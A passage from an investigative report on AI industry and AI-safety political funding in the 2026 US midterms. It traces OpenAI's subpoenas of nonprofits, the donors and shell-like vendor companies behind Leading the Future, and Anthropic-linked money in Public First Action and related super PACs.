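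It is harder to establish that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone. Lawyers in large commercial cases often ask for far more than they expect to get, and the company may have treated the nonprofits as it would a corporation. But several of its requests matched its political interests better than its legal ones. Bell called her foundation's subpoena a "fishing expedition" to learn the foundation's strategy on OpenAI's restructuring. *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics* reports that the subpoena arrived after the foundation led a petition to California's attorney general, who had to review the restructuring plan.

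The subpoenas did damage, whatever OpenAI's motive. Encode found lawyers who would work for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston said every insurer turned him down when he tried to buy legal insurance afterwards, at least one explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he told Field. He suggested that being uninsurable could also limit what a group felt able to say.

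Some OpenAI staff objected to the subpoenas. Joshua Achiam, who led its mission alignment team, wrote on X that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so. Speaking for himself, he warned that the company must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Former employees also criticised the subpoenas.

### What the subpoenas produced

Johnston's lawyers told him that the requests were unreasonable and he did not have to produce everything. As of October, he had not handed over the full set of documents. Encode formally answered that Musk had not funded it, and OpenAI did not try to enforce the rest of its demands, according to *OpenAI Served Subpoenas and Accused of Intimidation*, a post on the blog of the marketing firm Winsome Marketing. If that is correct, OpenAI got an answer to its question about Musk's funding and decided it could do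 without Encode's messages about SB 53.

The court was also losing patience with OpenAI's requests in a related dispute over evidence from Musk and Meta. OpenAI wanted Meta's documents about Musk's takeover bid. NDTV's *Musk's lawyers ask US judge to block OpenAI* reports that Musk's lawyers said OpenAI already had the relevant documents from him and xAI, while OpenAI denied that its requests were "expansive". In August, a judge who had earlier allowed OpenAI to investigate the bid said the court was reconsidering after "having seen the scope of the discovery" that the company was attempting. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that a magistrate judge ruled at the end of the month that further discovery on the bid and any role Meta had played in it would have to wait.

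That ruling weakened OpenAI's case for asking the nonprofits about Meta, but it did not cancel their subpoenas. OpenAI continued its effort, and the Future of Life Institute received its subpoena on October 2, about two months after OpenAI's lawyers began contacting its president, Max Tegmark.

When Kwon defended the subpoenas that month, he gave reasons for suspicion but cited no payment from Musk to any of the seven groups. OpenAI completed its restructuring before the end of October. The following April, a few weeks before the trial, Kwon asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk himself, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

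At trial, Musk claimed breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment and sought as much as $150 billion from Altman, Brockman and Microsoft for OpenAI's nonprofit, according to NPR's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). On May 18, 2026, an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. Because the verdict concerned only the filing deadline, it did not resolve whether Musk had paid any of OpenAI's critics.

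The trial was more useful to the critics. During it, EyesOnOpenAI wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, arguing that the testimony had revealed new evidence of OpenAI putting profit ahead of its mission. In Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), the coalition asked him to reopen the agreement that had allowed the restructuring. Charities had another reason to be wary by then, because the restructuring had left OpenAI's nonprofit with about $130 billion, making it one of the largest potential donors in the country. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* listed the subpoenas among the things that still unsettled charity leaders.

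## Who paid for Leading the Future and the other industry election groups?

In the second half of 2025, while OpenAI's lawyers were looking for secret donors behind small nonprofits, the company's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, the largest industry-aligned election network. Their gift is public because super PACs have to name their donors. Public records show much less about who funds the network's nonprofit and which firms produce its ads.

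### A network modelled on Fairshake

Leading the Future registered with the FEC on August 15, 2025. It leaves most of the election advertising to two other super PACs, American Mission, which supports Republicans, and Think Big, which supports Democrats. Bellingcat's investigation *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that Leading the Future had given each of them $20 million by the end of October 2026. The network also includes a Florida state committee and Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for federal pre-emption of state AI laws.

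The model was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC. Fairshake and its affiliates put $133 million into congressional races in 2024 and backed the winner in 52 of the 61 where they spent at least $100,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). They spent $40 million helping to defeat Sherrod Brown, a crypto sceptic who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Doug Calidas, who works for an AI safety group, told the newspaper that members of both parties were afraid the AI industry would do the same to them.

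The two networks also share people and donors. Josh Vlasto, who runs Leading the Future with Zac Moffatt, does communications work for Fairshake. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave Fairshake $23.8 million in 2025. Chris Lehane, now OpenAI's head of global affairs, often gets credit for designing the crypto industry's political strategy, according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*. But the networks don't always support the same candidates. In North Carolina, Leading the Future supported Laurie Buckhout for a House seat, though Fairshake had spent $2.3 million in 2024 to help her opponent beat her.

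### The donors on file

Nearly all of Leading the Future's money came from Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans. The first row of the table uses a total from Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026), which is more reliable. The other rows use FEC records that Campaign Legal Center (2026) cited in a complaint about the network.

| Donor | Amount | Committee that received it |
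|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders | $50 million combined | Leading the Future |
| Greg Brockman | $12.5 million | Leading the Future |
| Anna Brockman | $12.5 million | Leading the Future |
| Ron Conway, a venture capitalist | $500,000 | Think Big |
| Lonsdale Enterprises, apparently controlled by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale | $250,000 | American Mission |
| Perplexity, an AI company | $100,000 | Leading the Future |

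The $125 million that many accounts say Leading the Future raised seems to count $50 million twice. The Campaign Legal Center's complaint lists $25 million from Andreessen, $25 million from Horowitz and another $50 million from their firm. In a press release, Tech Oversight Project (2026) said the gifts under the founders' names appeared to be a partner donation from the firm. If so, the FEC's database lists the same money under both the firm's name and the founders' names.

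Other figures support this explanation. Public Citizen, a watchdog group, counted $50.1 million in corporate gifts to Leading the Future, which matches $50 million from the venture firm and $100,000 from Perplexity. According to FEC figures in Libnanews' *Demokratisches Primat von 2028* (2026), the super PAC received $75.98 million in total through October 14, 2026, too little to include another $50 million.

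The mistake was easy to miss because Leading the Future had announced the same number. But according to Fox News' *AI power players pour cash into competitive primaries* (2026), the $125 million was in "commitments" to the super PAC and associated organisations. By April the announced total had risen to more than $140 million. The difference between that total and the FEC's figure probably includes unpaid pledges, such as a second $25 million that the Brockmans reportedly decided not to give, and may include money for Build American AI, which does not report its donors to the FEC.

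Bellingcat nevertheless attributed the $125 million to FEC filings, and a tracker by Guardrails Alliance (2026), a rival super PAC, put the total at $125.5 million. If the Campaign Legal Center used the same method in its September study, its figure of over $180 million for the industry's political donations is also too high.

The super PAC received $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, all from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. It had raised roughly $50 million in 2025, which leaves less than $1 million of its total for the six and a half months after March 2026. The group had few backers, and because Andreessen Horowitz is an investor in OpenAI, both main sources of its money had a stake in that company.

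These donors also supported Donald Trump's super PAC, MAGA Inc. Brockman gave it $25 million in 2025, according to *Trump-aligned MAGA Inc. super PAC enters 2026 with $300 million stockpile* (Singh, 2026). That gift is separate from the couple's $25 million for Leading the Future. Post-election filings show that Andreessen and Horowitz each gave MAGA Inc. another $2.5 million, according to *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

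### What the trackers added

Because the main donors were already disclosed, outside researchers mostly examined the network's spending. In June 2026 Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, launched AI Money Watch, a website that uses FEC filings to show which candidates Leading the Future's affiliates support or oppose. Common Dreams (2026) reported that the site covered 21 races. Without it, voters would have to search each super PAC's records separately to find this information.

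The tracker showed that the network's three biggest beneficiaries at the time were Democrats, including former congressman Jesse Jackson Jr., who received $1.4 million in support. This is useful to know because the network's largest donors also gave to Trump. But Demand Progress went beyond the records when it said the site showed which candidates the super PAC was "buying", because spending on a candidate's behalf does not prove that the candidate promised anything in return. Common Dreams also called the money "dark", although the super PACs' main donors were public.

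AI Money Watch put the network's spending against Alex Bores at $5.7 million. Bores, a New York state assemblyman who had co-written the state's RAISE Act, was running for Congress in Manhattan. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis for The Intercept, that Leading the Future and its pro-regulation rival, Public First, had together spent $21.3 million for or against him by the end of the primary campaign. Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher in June.

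The $21.3 million does not measure how much the industry spent to stop Bores. Guardrails Alliance's tracker, using data through May, recorded $4.16 million spent in support of him and $2.86 million against him. Both sides spent heavily after that.

The Intercept also compared the networks' spending with independent ratings of each race. It found that they spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general election races. This would be hard to see from the FEC's records alone, which do not show whether a race is close. In one exception, American Mission spent over $2 million in South Carolina supporting Senator Darline Graham, a Republican who lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

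### Ads that leave out AI

Koltai analysed more than 300 online video ad campaigns for Bellingcat and found that many never mentioned AI. In Utah, Think Big promoted the Democrat Ben McAdams as someone who had "fought back against MAGA", while in Texas, American Mission called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future had funded both groups.

The Los Angeles Times reported that the network planned to copy Fairshake by talking about whatever mattered to voters, even if its ads left out AI. Craig Murphy, a Republican consultant in Texas, said the group was trying to help candidates instead of "talking about their own issue all the time".

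The ads against Bores show why donor disclosure may not help a viewer much. Bores used to work for Palantir, which has contracts with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations. Think Big sent voters texts and mailings urging them to "Reject Bores' hypocrisy on ICE." Bores said the claims were false and that he had left Palantir because of its work for ICE.

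A Manhattan voter who wanted to know who paid for these messages could look up Think Big on the FEC's website and see that most of its money came from Leading the Future. A second search would show that Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans were donors to Leading the Future. But the voter would still have to work out why technology investors cared about a candidate's record on immigration. The donors were mainly concerned about his AI law, and the ads gave voters no reason to think about it.

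Bores pointed out that Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder who supported Trump's border crackdown, was also a donor to the network. That makes the attack look opportunistic, although the $250,000 recorded from Lonsdale's company went to American Mission, not to the group attacking Bores.

Leading the Future was open about its role to people who followed politics closely. In a December 2025 press release, it named both super PACs as part of its network, linked to their first ads and called for a national framework for AI rules (Leading the Future, 2025). Bores said that the industry's openness about why it opposed him had been "nothing but a benefit so far". But few voters read super PACs' press releases. The super PACs on the other side also ran ads that did not mention AI, so their viewers faced much the same difficulty.

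### Was it OpenAI's money?

*AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) listed OpenAI among Leading the Future's funders when the group launched. FEC records list the Brockmans instead, and OpenAI says they gave in a "personal capacity". The distinction matters because OpenAI has publicly called for federal safety rules, while Leading the Future opposes rules that would "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Brockman wrote on X in 2025 that supporting AI did not mean opposing regulation.

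OpenAI has denied making the donation and has also denied supporting or directing Leading the Future, according to statements collected by Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry. A spokesperson told Wired that OpenAI had no corporate affiliation with Leading the Future or Build American AI and had given them no funding "or any other support". In June 2026, the company wrote that it did not direct Leading the Future's activities "or have visibility into their operations".

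These statements are hard to reconcile with how the network began. The Wall Street Journal reported that Brockman, Lehane and Collin McCune, Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, took part in early discussions about the need to shape AI policy. Wired reported that Lehane, a senior OpenAI executive, "helped set up" Leading the Future. Lehane told the magazine that he was not involved in its daily work and had given it no feedback since the launch. If that is true, OpenAI may not support the network now.

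Brockman also made the line between himself and the company less clear by telling Wired that his political donations served OpenAI's founding mission. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, wrote that congressional offices routinely described Leading the Future's wishes as OpenAI's because the company's top executives funded the network. His account shows how the donation affected OpenAI's reputation in Congress, but it doesn't show that the company was instructing the network. A pseudonymous OpenAI employee known as Roon said that Leading the Future and the company's policy staff had opposite views on some issues.

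Teddy Schleifer, a New York Times reporter, argued that personal donations let a company disown a gift that causes trouble and take credit for one that helps. FEC records cannot show whether a donor was acting for his employer, and the donor's explanation of his motives is nearly impossible to disprove.

Leading the Future's spokesperson, Jesse Hunt, did not address the Brockmans' gift when Reuters asked about it. He said the group wanted members of Congress who would support a "strong, responsible national regulatory AI framework".

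### Build American AI's unnamed donors

The most direct challenge to OpenAI's denials came from Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI and earlier ran the Digital First Project. In June 2026, he referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text message to Transformer's Veronica Irwin. OpenAI denied it. Leamer was in a good position to know, but he may have been using the company's name loosely to mean Brockman, as many people in Washington did. A public donor list could settle the matter, but Build American AI does not have to provide one.

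Build American AI has one known donor, Leading the Future, which gave it $500,000 by the end of 2025, according to FEC records. Transformer compared that sum with the group's ad spending, using data from Google and Meta. By the beginning of March 2026, the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on ads asking people to sign up as supporters and help the United States "beat China" in AI.

The group then advertised its list of more than 500,000 supporters as "grassroots" advocates. Giving an email address in response to a paid ad takes much less commitment than organising a local campaign, though these supporters may well have agreed with the ads. Build American AI and Leading the Future did not answer Transformer's questions about this.

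The known grant would barely have covered those ads, let alone salaries or the group's later campaign to pay social media influencers. According to Axios' figures, all of Leading the Future's transfers to affiliates in the first quarter of 2026 went to American Mission, Think Big and the Florida committee. Build American AI therefore probably had other donors by March. They could be the same people who fund the super PAC, or companies that don't want to be named in its reports.

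### The Delaware companies

The Intercept reported in October 2026 that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. American Mission and Think Big paid the corporations this money for ads and other campaign services. The donors who supplied it were mostly disclosed, but the firms that did the work were not.

American Mission paid $17.4 million to Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big paid $21.3 million to Lantern Production Consultants, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes The Intercept's findings. Think Big's payments covered many races, so they are a different figure from the two sides' combined spending on Bores, which also totaled $21.3 million.

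The Campaign Legal Center had complained to the FEC about these payments on May 5, when they came to a little over $10.5 million. It argued that the two companies were shells that existed to hide the real vendors, and it had several reasons for suspicion:

- Both companies registered in Delaware on October 30, 2025, about five weeks before the super PACs began advertising.
- Both used private mailbox services in Nevada as their addresses, and neither had a website.
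- Lantern had no other known client. Summit had only one, the network's Florida committee.
- The super PACs reported paying them for an unusually wide range of work, including polling, television ads, text messages and even banking or payment processing fees.

Together, these facts make it unlikely that either company was an ordinary advertising agency looking for business. But the complaint did not identify who owned the companies or name any vendor whose work they had concealed. A consultant could have set them up to keep this client's accounts separate, although it is harder to see why a consultant would need to stay anonymous.

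Whether the arrangement was illegal depends on how independent the companies were. A 1983 FEC opinion allows a political committee to omit an independent vendor's subcontractors from its reports. The vendor in that case was a media firm that had negotiated its contract at arm's length, shared no staff with the campaign and expected to have other clients. The Campaign Legal Center argued that Summit and Lantern failed this test.

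The FEC has penalised some attempts to hide payees. In one case, a 1996 Senate campaign paid for phone calls through its media firm because it did not want to list a company linked to David Duke, a white supremacist. The media firm only passed on the money. But in 2022 three commissioners voted to dismiss a complaint about another committee's subcontractors, arguing that a committee had to name subcontractors only if the company it paid directly was "merely a conduit". Under that narrower reading, the payments through Summit and Lantern might be lawful if the two companies did some real work themselves.

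Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests that vendors might not have wanted the public to know they were working against AI regulation. Political consultants also tend to work for only one party and may fear losing clients if they join a network that supports both. These motives are plausible guesses. The secrecy also makes it harder to check whether a super PAC and a candidate are using the same consultants, which can be a sign of illegal co-ordination.

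Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept, but it had told Wired that its tactics were legal. Because the FEC still lacked a quorum, the super PACs could keep using the companies throughout the campaign without a ruling.

### Meta and Innovation Council Action

Meta set up its own election groups and concentrated on state politics. By February 2026 it had announced plans to put $20 million into a super PAC in California and $45 million into the American Technology Excellence Project. The combined $65 million is close to what Leading the Future had raised from all its donors, but it attracted less national attention. Voters have to look for state election spending in each state's records, because FEC filings don't cover all of it. Meta's role in these groups was public from the start, unlike its early funding of the American Edge Project.

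Innovation Council Action announced an even larger sum, $100 million, but there is almost no record of the money. The nonprofit launched in March 2026 under Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, and planned to score members of Congress on their support for Trump's AI agenda. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, endorsed it. The White House had been unhappy that Leading the Future supported Democrats as well as Republicans, and the new group looked more loyal.

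Almost three months later, Transformer found no sign of the promised spending and little activity beyond social media posts and a YouTube video, with 15 views, praising American AI companies. Innovation Council Action said that earlier reports about its spending were still accurate. It could have been saving its money for the autumn, or it could have spent some in ways that would show up only on its tax return. Outsiders could not tell whether the group had raised the $100 million it had announced without a list of donors or any record of payments.

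## Who paid for Public First Action and the other pro-safety election groups?

Innovation Council Action announced a huge sum, but there is almost no record of it spending the money. Public First Action, the main opponent of Leading the Future, spent heavily, and its super PACs filed detailed reports. But most of the money in those reports can be traced only as far as Public First Action itself.

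Former members of Congress Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, founded Public First Action in November 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). It is a 501(c)(4), so it can keep its donors' names private, and it funds three super PACs. Carson leads Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats, and Stewart leads Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*, part of a database of tech money in politics. The third, Public First, is bipartisan and mostly passes money to the other two.

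The group wants developers of the most powerful models to tell the public more about how they manage risks. It also supports export controls on AI chips, and it opposes federal pre-emption of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. Transformer pointed out that the group's website listed "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. In *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington*, Pigman (2026) reported for the news agency AFP that, as of February 2026, the group planned to back 30 to 50 candidates in state and federal races.

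### Anthropic's restricted gift

On February 12, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it was giving Public First Action $20 million to support public education about AI and promote safeguards. In the announcement, Anthropic complained that "vast resources" had gone to opposing political organisations, but did not say whether the gift could pay for election ads.

Many journalists assumed that Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action could be used to influence federal elections. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) put the assumption in its headline, and Pigman described the recipient as a competing super PAC. Transformer had made the same assumption, but in April it asked Anthropic whether the gift complied with the federal ban on political contributions by government contractors. Anthropic replied that it had "restricted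 its donation from being used to influence federal elections", according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had mentioned this restriction in the two months since the gift was announced.

The contractor ban probably explains the restriction, but not why nobody corrected the news reports. Transformer argued that the confusion had helped Public First Action, because other donors might have found the group more credible, and because candidates who thought Anthropic was paying for election ads had less reason to fear Leading the Future. That is plausible, though Transformer had no evidence that anyone planned the confusion.

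The restriction is also looser than it seems. Public First Action ran ads saying that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking viewers to call him about AI safeguards. Because the ads did not tell anyone how to vote, they may not count as political activity under IRS rules. Transformer did not establish who paid for them, but Anthropic's money could have paid for ads of this kind.

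In July, Anthropic (2026) gave the group another $20 million and said that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate for "federal, state, or local office". The April statement had covered only federal elections. Either the company had described only part of its original terms in April or it had tightened them since.

### The $5.5 million calculation

A week after reporting the restriction, Transformer used it to work out how much election money had come from unnamed donors. The super PACs' newly released reports for the first quarter of 2026 showed that Public First Action had given them at least $5.5 million. Anthropic was Public First Action's only publicly known donor, and Anthropic's money could not go to federal elections, so all of the $5.5 million must have come from donors who had not been publicly identified.

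Citation Needed lists seven payments from Public First Action to its super PACs between December 24, 2025, and February 24, 2026, totaling $5.55 million.

The second step holds only if Public First Action kept Anthropic's money separate. Outsiders cannot inspect the group's accounts and have only Anthropic's statement about the terms. Even if the group followed those terms, the gift could still have helped the super PACs indirectly, because $20 million for research, polling and staff would let Public First Action save other donations for elections.

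Transformer went slightly beyond its evidence when it wrote that the other donors had "declined to expose their identity". Some of them may have given for the group's general work without knowing that any of the money would go to a super PAC. Some may also have given openly elsewhere. For example, a researcher could have donated anonymously to the nonprofit and been named as a donor to a super PAC.

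Public First Action told Transformer that its general policy was not to comment on its donors. The largest named individual donor to its super PACs at the time was Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who had given $500,000. Cohen told Transformer that using a nonprofit in this way "seems pretty standard". He said he had donated to fight the AI industry's political spending, and was particularly motivated by "the OpenAI/a16z PAC", meaning Leading the Future.

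The practice is common, as Cohen said, but Transformer found no other AI-related 501(c)(4) that was funding super PACs at the time.

### How much the total grew

The April figure was soon out of date. The table shows what each super PAC had received by September 30, 2026, excluding transfers between them, which would otherwise be counted twice. The figures come from the FEC data in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) and, for the Republican group, Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). The last column shows spending up to the start of December.

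| Super PAC | From Public First Action | From named individuals | Use of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | $1.0 million | $3.9 million | Gave about $4.35 million to the other two |
| Jobs and Democracy | $15.4 million | $0.2 million | Spent $18.5 million on races, including $15.0 million supporting Alex Bores |
| Defending Our Values | $7.9 million | $0.2 million | Spent $7.9 million on races, mostly supporting Republicans |
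| Total | $24.3 million | $4.3 million | |

Koltai reached the same totals for the nonprofit's payments. By Transformer's reasoning, money from unnamed donors had grown from $5.5 million to $24.3 million in six months and was more than five times what named individuals had given.

Public First Action announced much larger sums for itself. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) reported in February that the group had raised nearly $50 million and now hoped for $75 million. When Transformer asked in April whether that figure referred to the nonprofit or to the super PACs, a spokesperson did not answer. In June the group said it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. Anthropic had not given any more money by then.

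If the June total is accurate, at least $55 million of it came from donors the public could not identify. That figure excludes Anthropic's first gift and everything that named individuals gave to the super PACs. But announced totals can include pledges, as Leading the Future's apparently did. Public First Action's tax return should eventually show the actual amount. Anthropic's second gift in July would bring the total to over $100 million.

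That second gift may help the super PACs even if none of it reaches them. People usually interpret the IRS rule on 501(c)(4) groups to mean that these groups must spend less than half their money on election work. A group that gives $24.3 million to super PACs therefore has to spend at least as much on other work, and Anthropic's $40 million can pay for that.

The group also spent money outside its own three super PACs. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that in October it gave another $3 million to a super PAC backing the congressional campaign of Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047. They attributed the gift to "Public First" without saying which part of the network paid. The super PAC of that name had less than $500,000 at the end of September, so the money probably came from the nonprofit.

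After the election, Public First said it had spent more than $63 million on the midterms, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The two super PACs that bought ads had reported spending only about $26.4 million on federal races. The rest could include gifts to other groups, spending on state races, and issue ads like the ones about Gottheimer. If issue ads were a large part of it, Anthropic's restricted money may have paid for some of what Public First counted as midterm spending.

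### The donors with names

People who work at Anthropic gave about $3.4 million of the $4.3 million that came from named individuals. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC on May 4. Peter Lofgren, a member of its technical staff, gave just over $1 million across two of the super PACs. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at the company, gave $600,000 across all three. Shauna Kravec gave $500,000 and Nicholas Joseph gave $250,000.

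Employees of its competitors also contributed. Kate Woolverton of Google DeepMind gave $250,000, Todor Markov of Meta's Superintelligence Labs gave $100,000, and Dillon Bowen of OpenAI gave $5,000. Their employers had no known part in these gifts, and Meta was funding super PACs of its own.

Several of the largest gifts came shortly before Bores's June 23 primary. Lofgren, Leike, Joseph and Kravec gave a combined $2.15 million to the Public First super PAC between June 8 and June 11. On June 12, the PAC sent $2 million to Jobs and Democracy, which was supporting Bores. The report listing their gifts and Amodei's came out on July 15, three weeks after Bores lost.

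Amodei's gift raises the same question as Greg Brockman's donation to Leading the Future, because Amodei runs a company that says it isn't paying for election campaigns. His personal money could be spent on them, and he may not separate his own worries about AI from his company's interests.

### Is it safety money or industry money?

People who count political donations by AI companies have mostly treated Public First's money as industry money. The Campaign Legal Center included Anthropic in what it called "Big AI", a small group of companies, executives and investors trying to determine how the government regulates them. Sledge analysed spending by Public First and Leading the Future together as AI industry money. NDTV Profit described both networks as "unabashed promoters of AI largely backed by tech money".

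Transformer's *About This Tracker* describes the tracker's subject as spending by AI industry political committees, but each of the tracker's pages on the Public First network has the label "Pro-safety".

Some of the counts are hard to defend. Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries* lists $15,398,985 in AI industry contributions to Jobs and Democracy, the same amount Public First Action gave it. The only AI company known to have funded Public First Action had barred its money from being used in elections, so the database counts money from unknown donors as industry money. It also describes Jobs and Democracy as supporting "pro-artificial intelligence industry candidates", although the super PAC spent most of its money on the co-author of New York's AI safety law.

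The Campaign Legal Center's study has a related problem. It described the $180 million in donations it counted, including Anthropic's, as part of an open effort to elect candidates, but Anthropic had said two months earlier that neither of its gifts could be used for that purpose. Leaving Anthropic out would also be misleading, because the company was plainly trying to influence Congress and the study also covered "dark money" groups.

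Anthropic has a commercial interest in the rules. According to the Campaign Legal Center, it is worth close to $1 trillion, and any law on the most powerful models would apply to it and its main competitors. David Sacks, while he was President Trump's AI adviser, accused it of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was exaggerating the dangers of AI to get rules that would protect it from competition. Citation Needed reports that critics think the company's policies would benefit its business.

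In its February announcement, Anthropic denied that the policies were for its own benefit. It said that transparency rules should apply only to companies developing the most powerful models, which would spare most start-ups. In July the company went further, calling for governments to have a way to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. This power could seriously harm Anthropic if a regulator used it on one of the company's own models.

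But Anthropic might still gain from rules that hurt it, if they hurt its competitors more. A company that already tests its models and publishes safety plans would spend less to comply than one starting from nothing. Chip export controls would also slow its Chinese competitors. These are reasons to examine the details of the policies Anthropic supports, but they don't show that it is insincere, since a company can believe in a policy that also helps it.

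The $40 million is both industry money, because an AI developer gave it, and safety money, because it pays for a campaign to regulate AI developers more strictly. Nobody outside the network can say whether the same is true of the $24.3 million that reached the super PACs. Judging by the named donors, much of it appears to have come from AI researchers, many of them at Anthropic, but people who give publicly may be quite different from those who give anonymously.

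### DREAM NYC

DREAM NYC, a separate super PAC that supported Bores, got its money directly from individuals, unlike the Public First network. It had raised $1.2 million by June 3, 2026. Transformer's tracker covers the first months, and DREAM NYC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed with the FEC on June 11, before the primary, covers the rest.

Daniel Ziegler, a machine learning researcher at Anthropic, gave about two-thirds of the money: $290,000 by the end of March and another $500,000 in May. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works at OpenAI, gave $200,000 to support Bores while OpenAI's president co-funded a campaign against Bores. Two employees of the trading firm Jane Street, Dylan Mavrides and Zane Grube, gave $150,000 between them.

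Voters could learn from this report who had funded DREAM NYC up to June 3, but the group's spending then rose quickly. A notice Dream NYC (2026) filed on the same day, for $55,034 of mailers, put its total spending on the race at almost $1.67 million. A week earlier the total had been about $919,000, and the group had only $104,000 in the bank. It must have received several hundred thousand dollars in new donations or run up bills it had not yet paid. Any new donors from those last weeks would not appear in a regular report until after the primary.

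More seriously, Transformer reported that a government accountability group had said DREAM NYC's ties to Bores' campaign were close enough to suggest possible illegal co-ordination. If a super PAC plans its ads with a candidate, the law treats the ads as a contribution to the campaign, and a campaign may not accept one that large.

Close ties are a reason to investigate, but they do not prove that anyone planned ads together. DREAM NYC's reports cannot show whether anyone did, because they record donors and payments, not conversations. The FEC could have demanded emails and testimony, but it lacked the quorum needed to open a case.

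DREAM NYC's reports also show why investigators should be cautious about treating a private mailbox as suspicious. DREAM NYC used one in Washington, and Prestige WW Inc, the consultancy through which it paid for the mailers, gave one in Virginia as its address. The Campaign Legal Center had cited private mailboxes among its reasons for suspecting the companies that Leading the Future's affiliates paid. Its complaint included much other evidence, and a mailbox alone would not have justified it.

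### Guardrails Alliance and other late arrivals

Guardrails Alliance entered the midterms in June 2026 as a $5 million super PAC of tech workers and unions, according to Constantin's *Guardrails Alliance* (2026). Democratic organisers founded it, and it campaigns for workers' rights as well as AI safety rules. At the end of that month it reported just under $400,000 in cash, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. The $5 million may have been a budget or a set of pledges, or some of it may have been held elsewhere in the organisation.

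Guardrails Alliance had raised $11.7 million by October through its super PAC and a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). The super PAC reported $1.65 million in new donations in mid-October, but without a breakdown of the combined total, it is unclear how much went to the nonprofit, which can keep its donors anonymous. Curi described the group as "tech-worker-backed", which indicates the type of donor but not who they are.

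Guardrails Alliance also published accounts of its opponents' money. A page in its name, *Who's behind it*, presents Marc Andreessen, Joe Lonsdale and Greg Brockman in the style of police files, with numbered "subjects" and lists of "charges", but names no donor to Guardrails Alliance. Its web address is of a kind developers use for previews, so the page may be a draft, and a final version might have corrected its mistakes. It calls Brockman OpenAI's former president, although he still holds the post, and repeats the apparently inflated $125 million total for Leading the Future.

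Another new group, Tomorrow Together, spent $6.5 million on candidates who wanted more regulation, according to Riccardi's *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028*. Curi reported in mid-October that safety groups and individual donors had together spent $48 million on the elections, citing an analysis that an unnamed source had shared with Axios.

Curi's interviews better explain why people donated. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community, said he started giving after seeing Leading the Future's early fundraising. He did not want a repeat of 2024, when, in his view, crypto money gave that industry too much influence over candidates. Like Cohen, he was reacting to an opponent whose donors and plans were public.

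### What opponents did with the names

Sacks, then a government official, made the sharpest attack on these donors. He accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, called it "left-wing" and said it had kept on Democratic-aligned staff to "lobby for the old Biden AI agenda". Pigman quoted these remarks in February, the day after Anthropic announced its first gift. In September, Trump's allies opened what Curi described as a new front against Anthropic and safety advocates connected with effective altruism.

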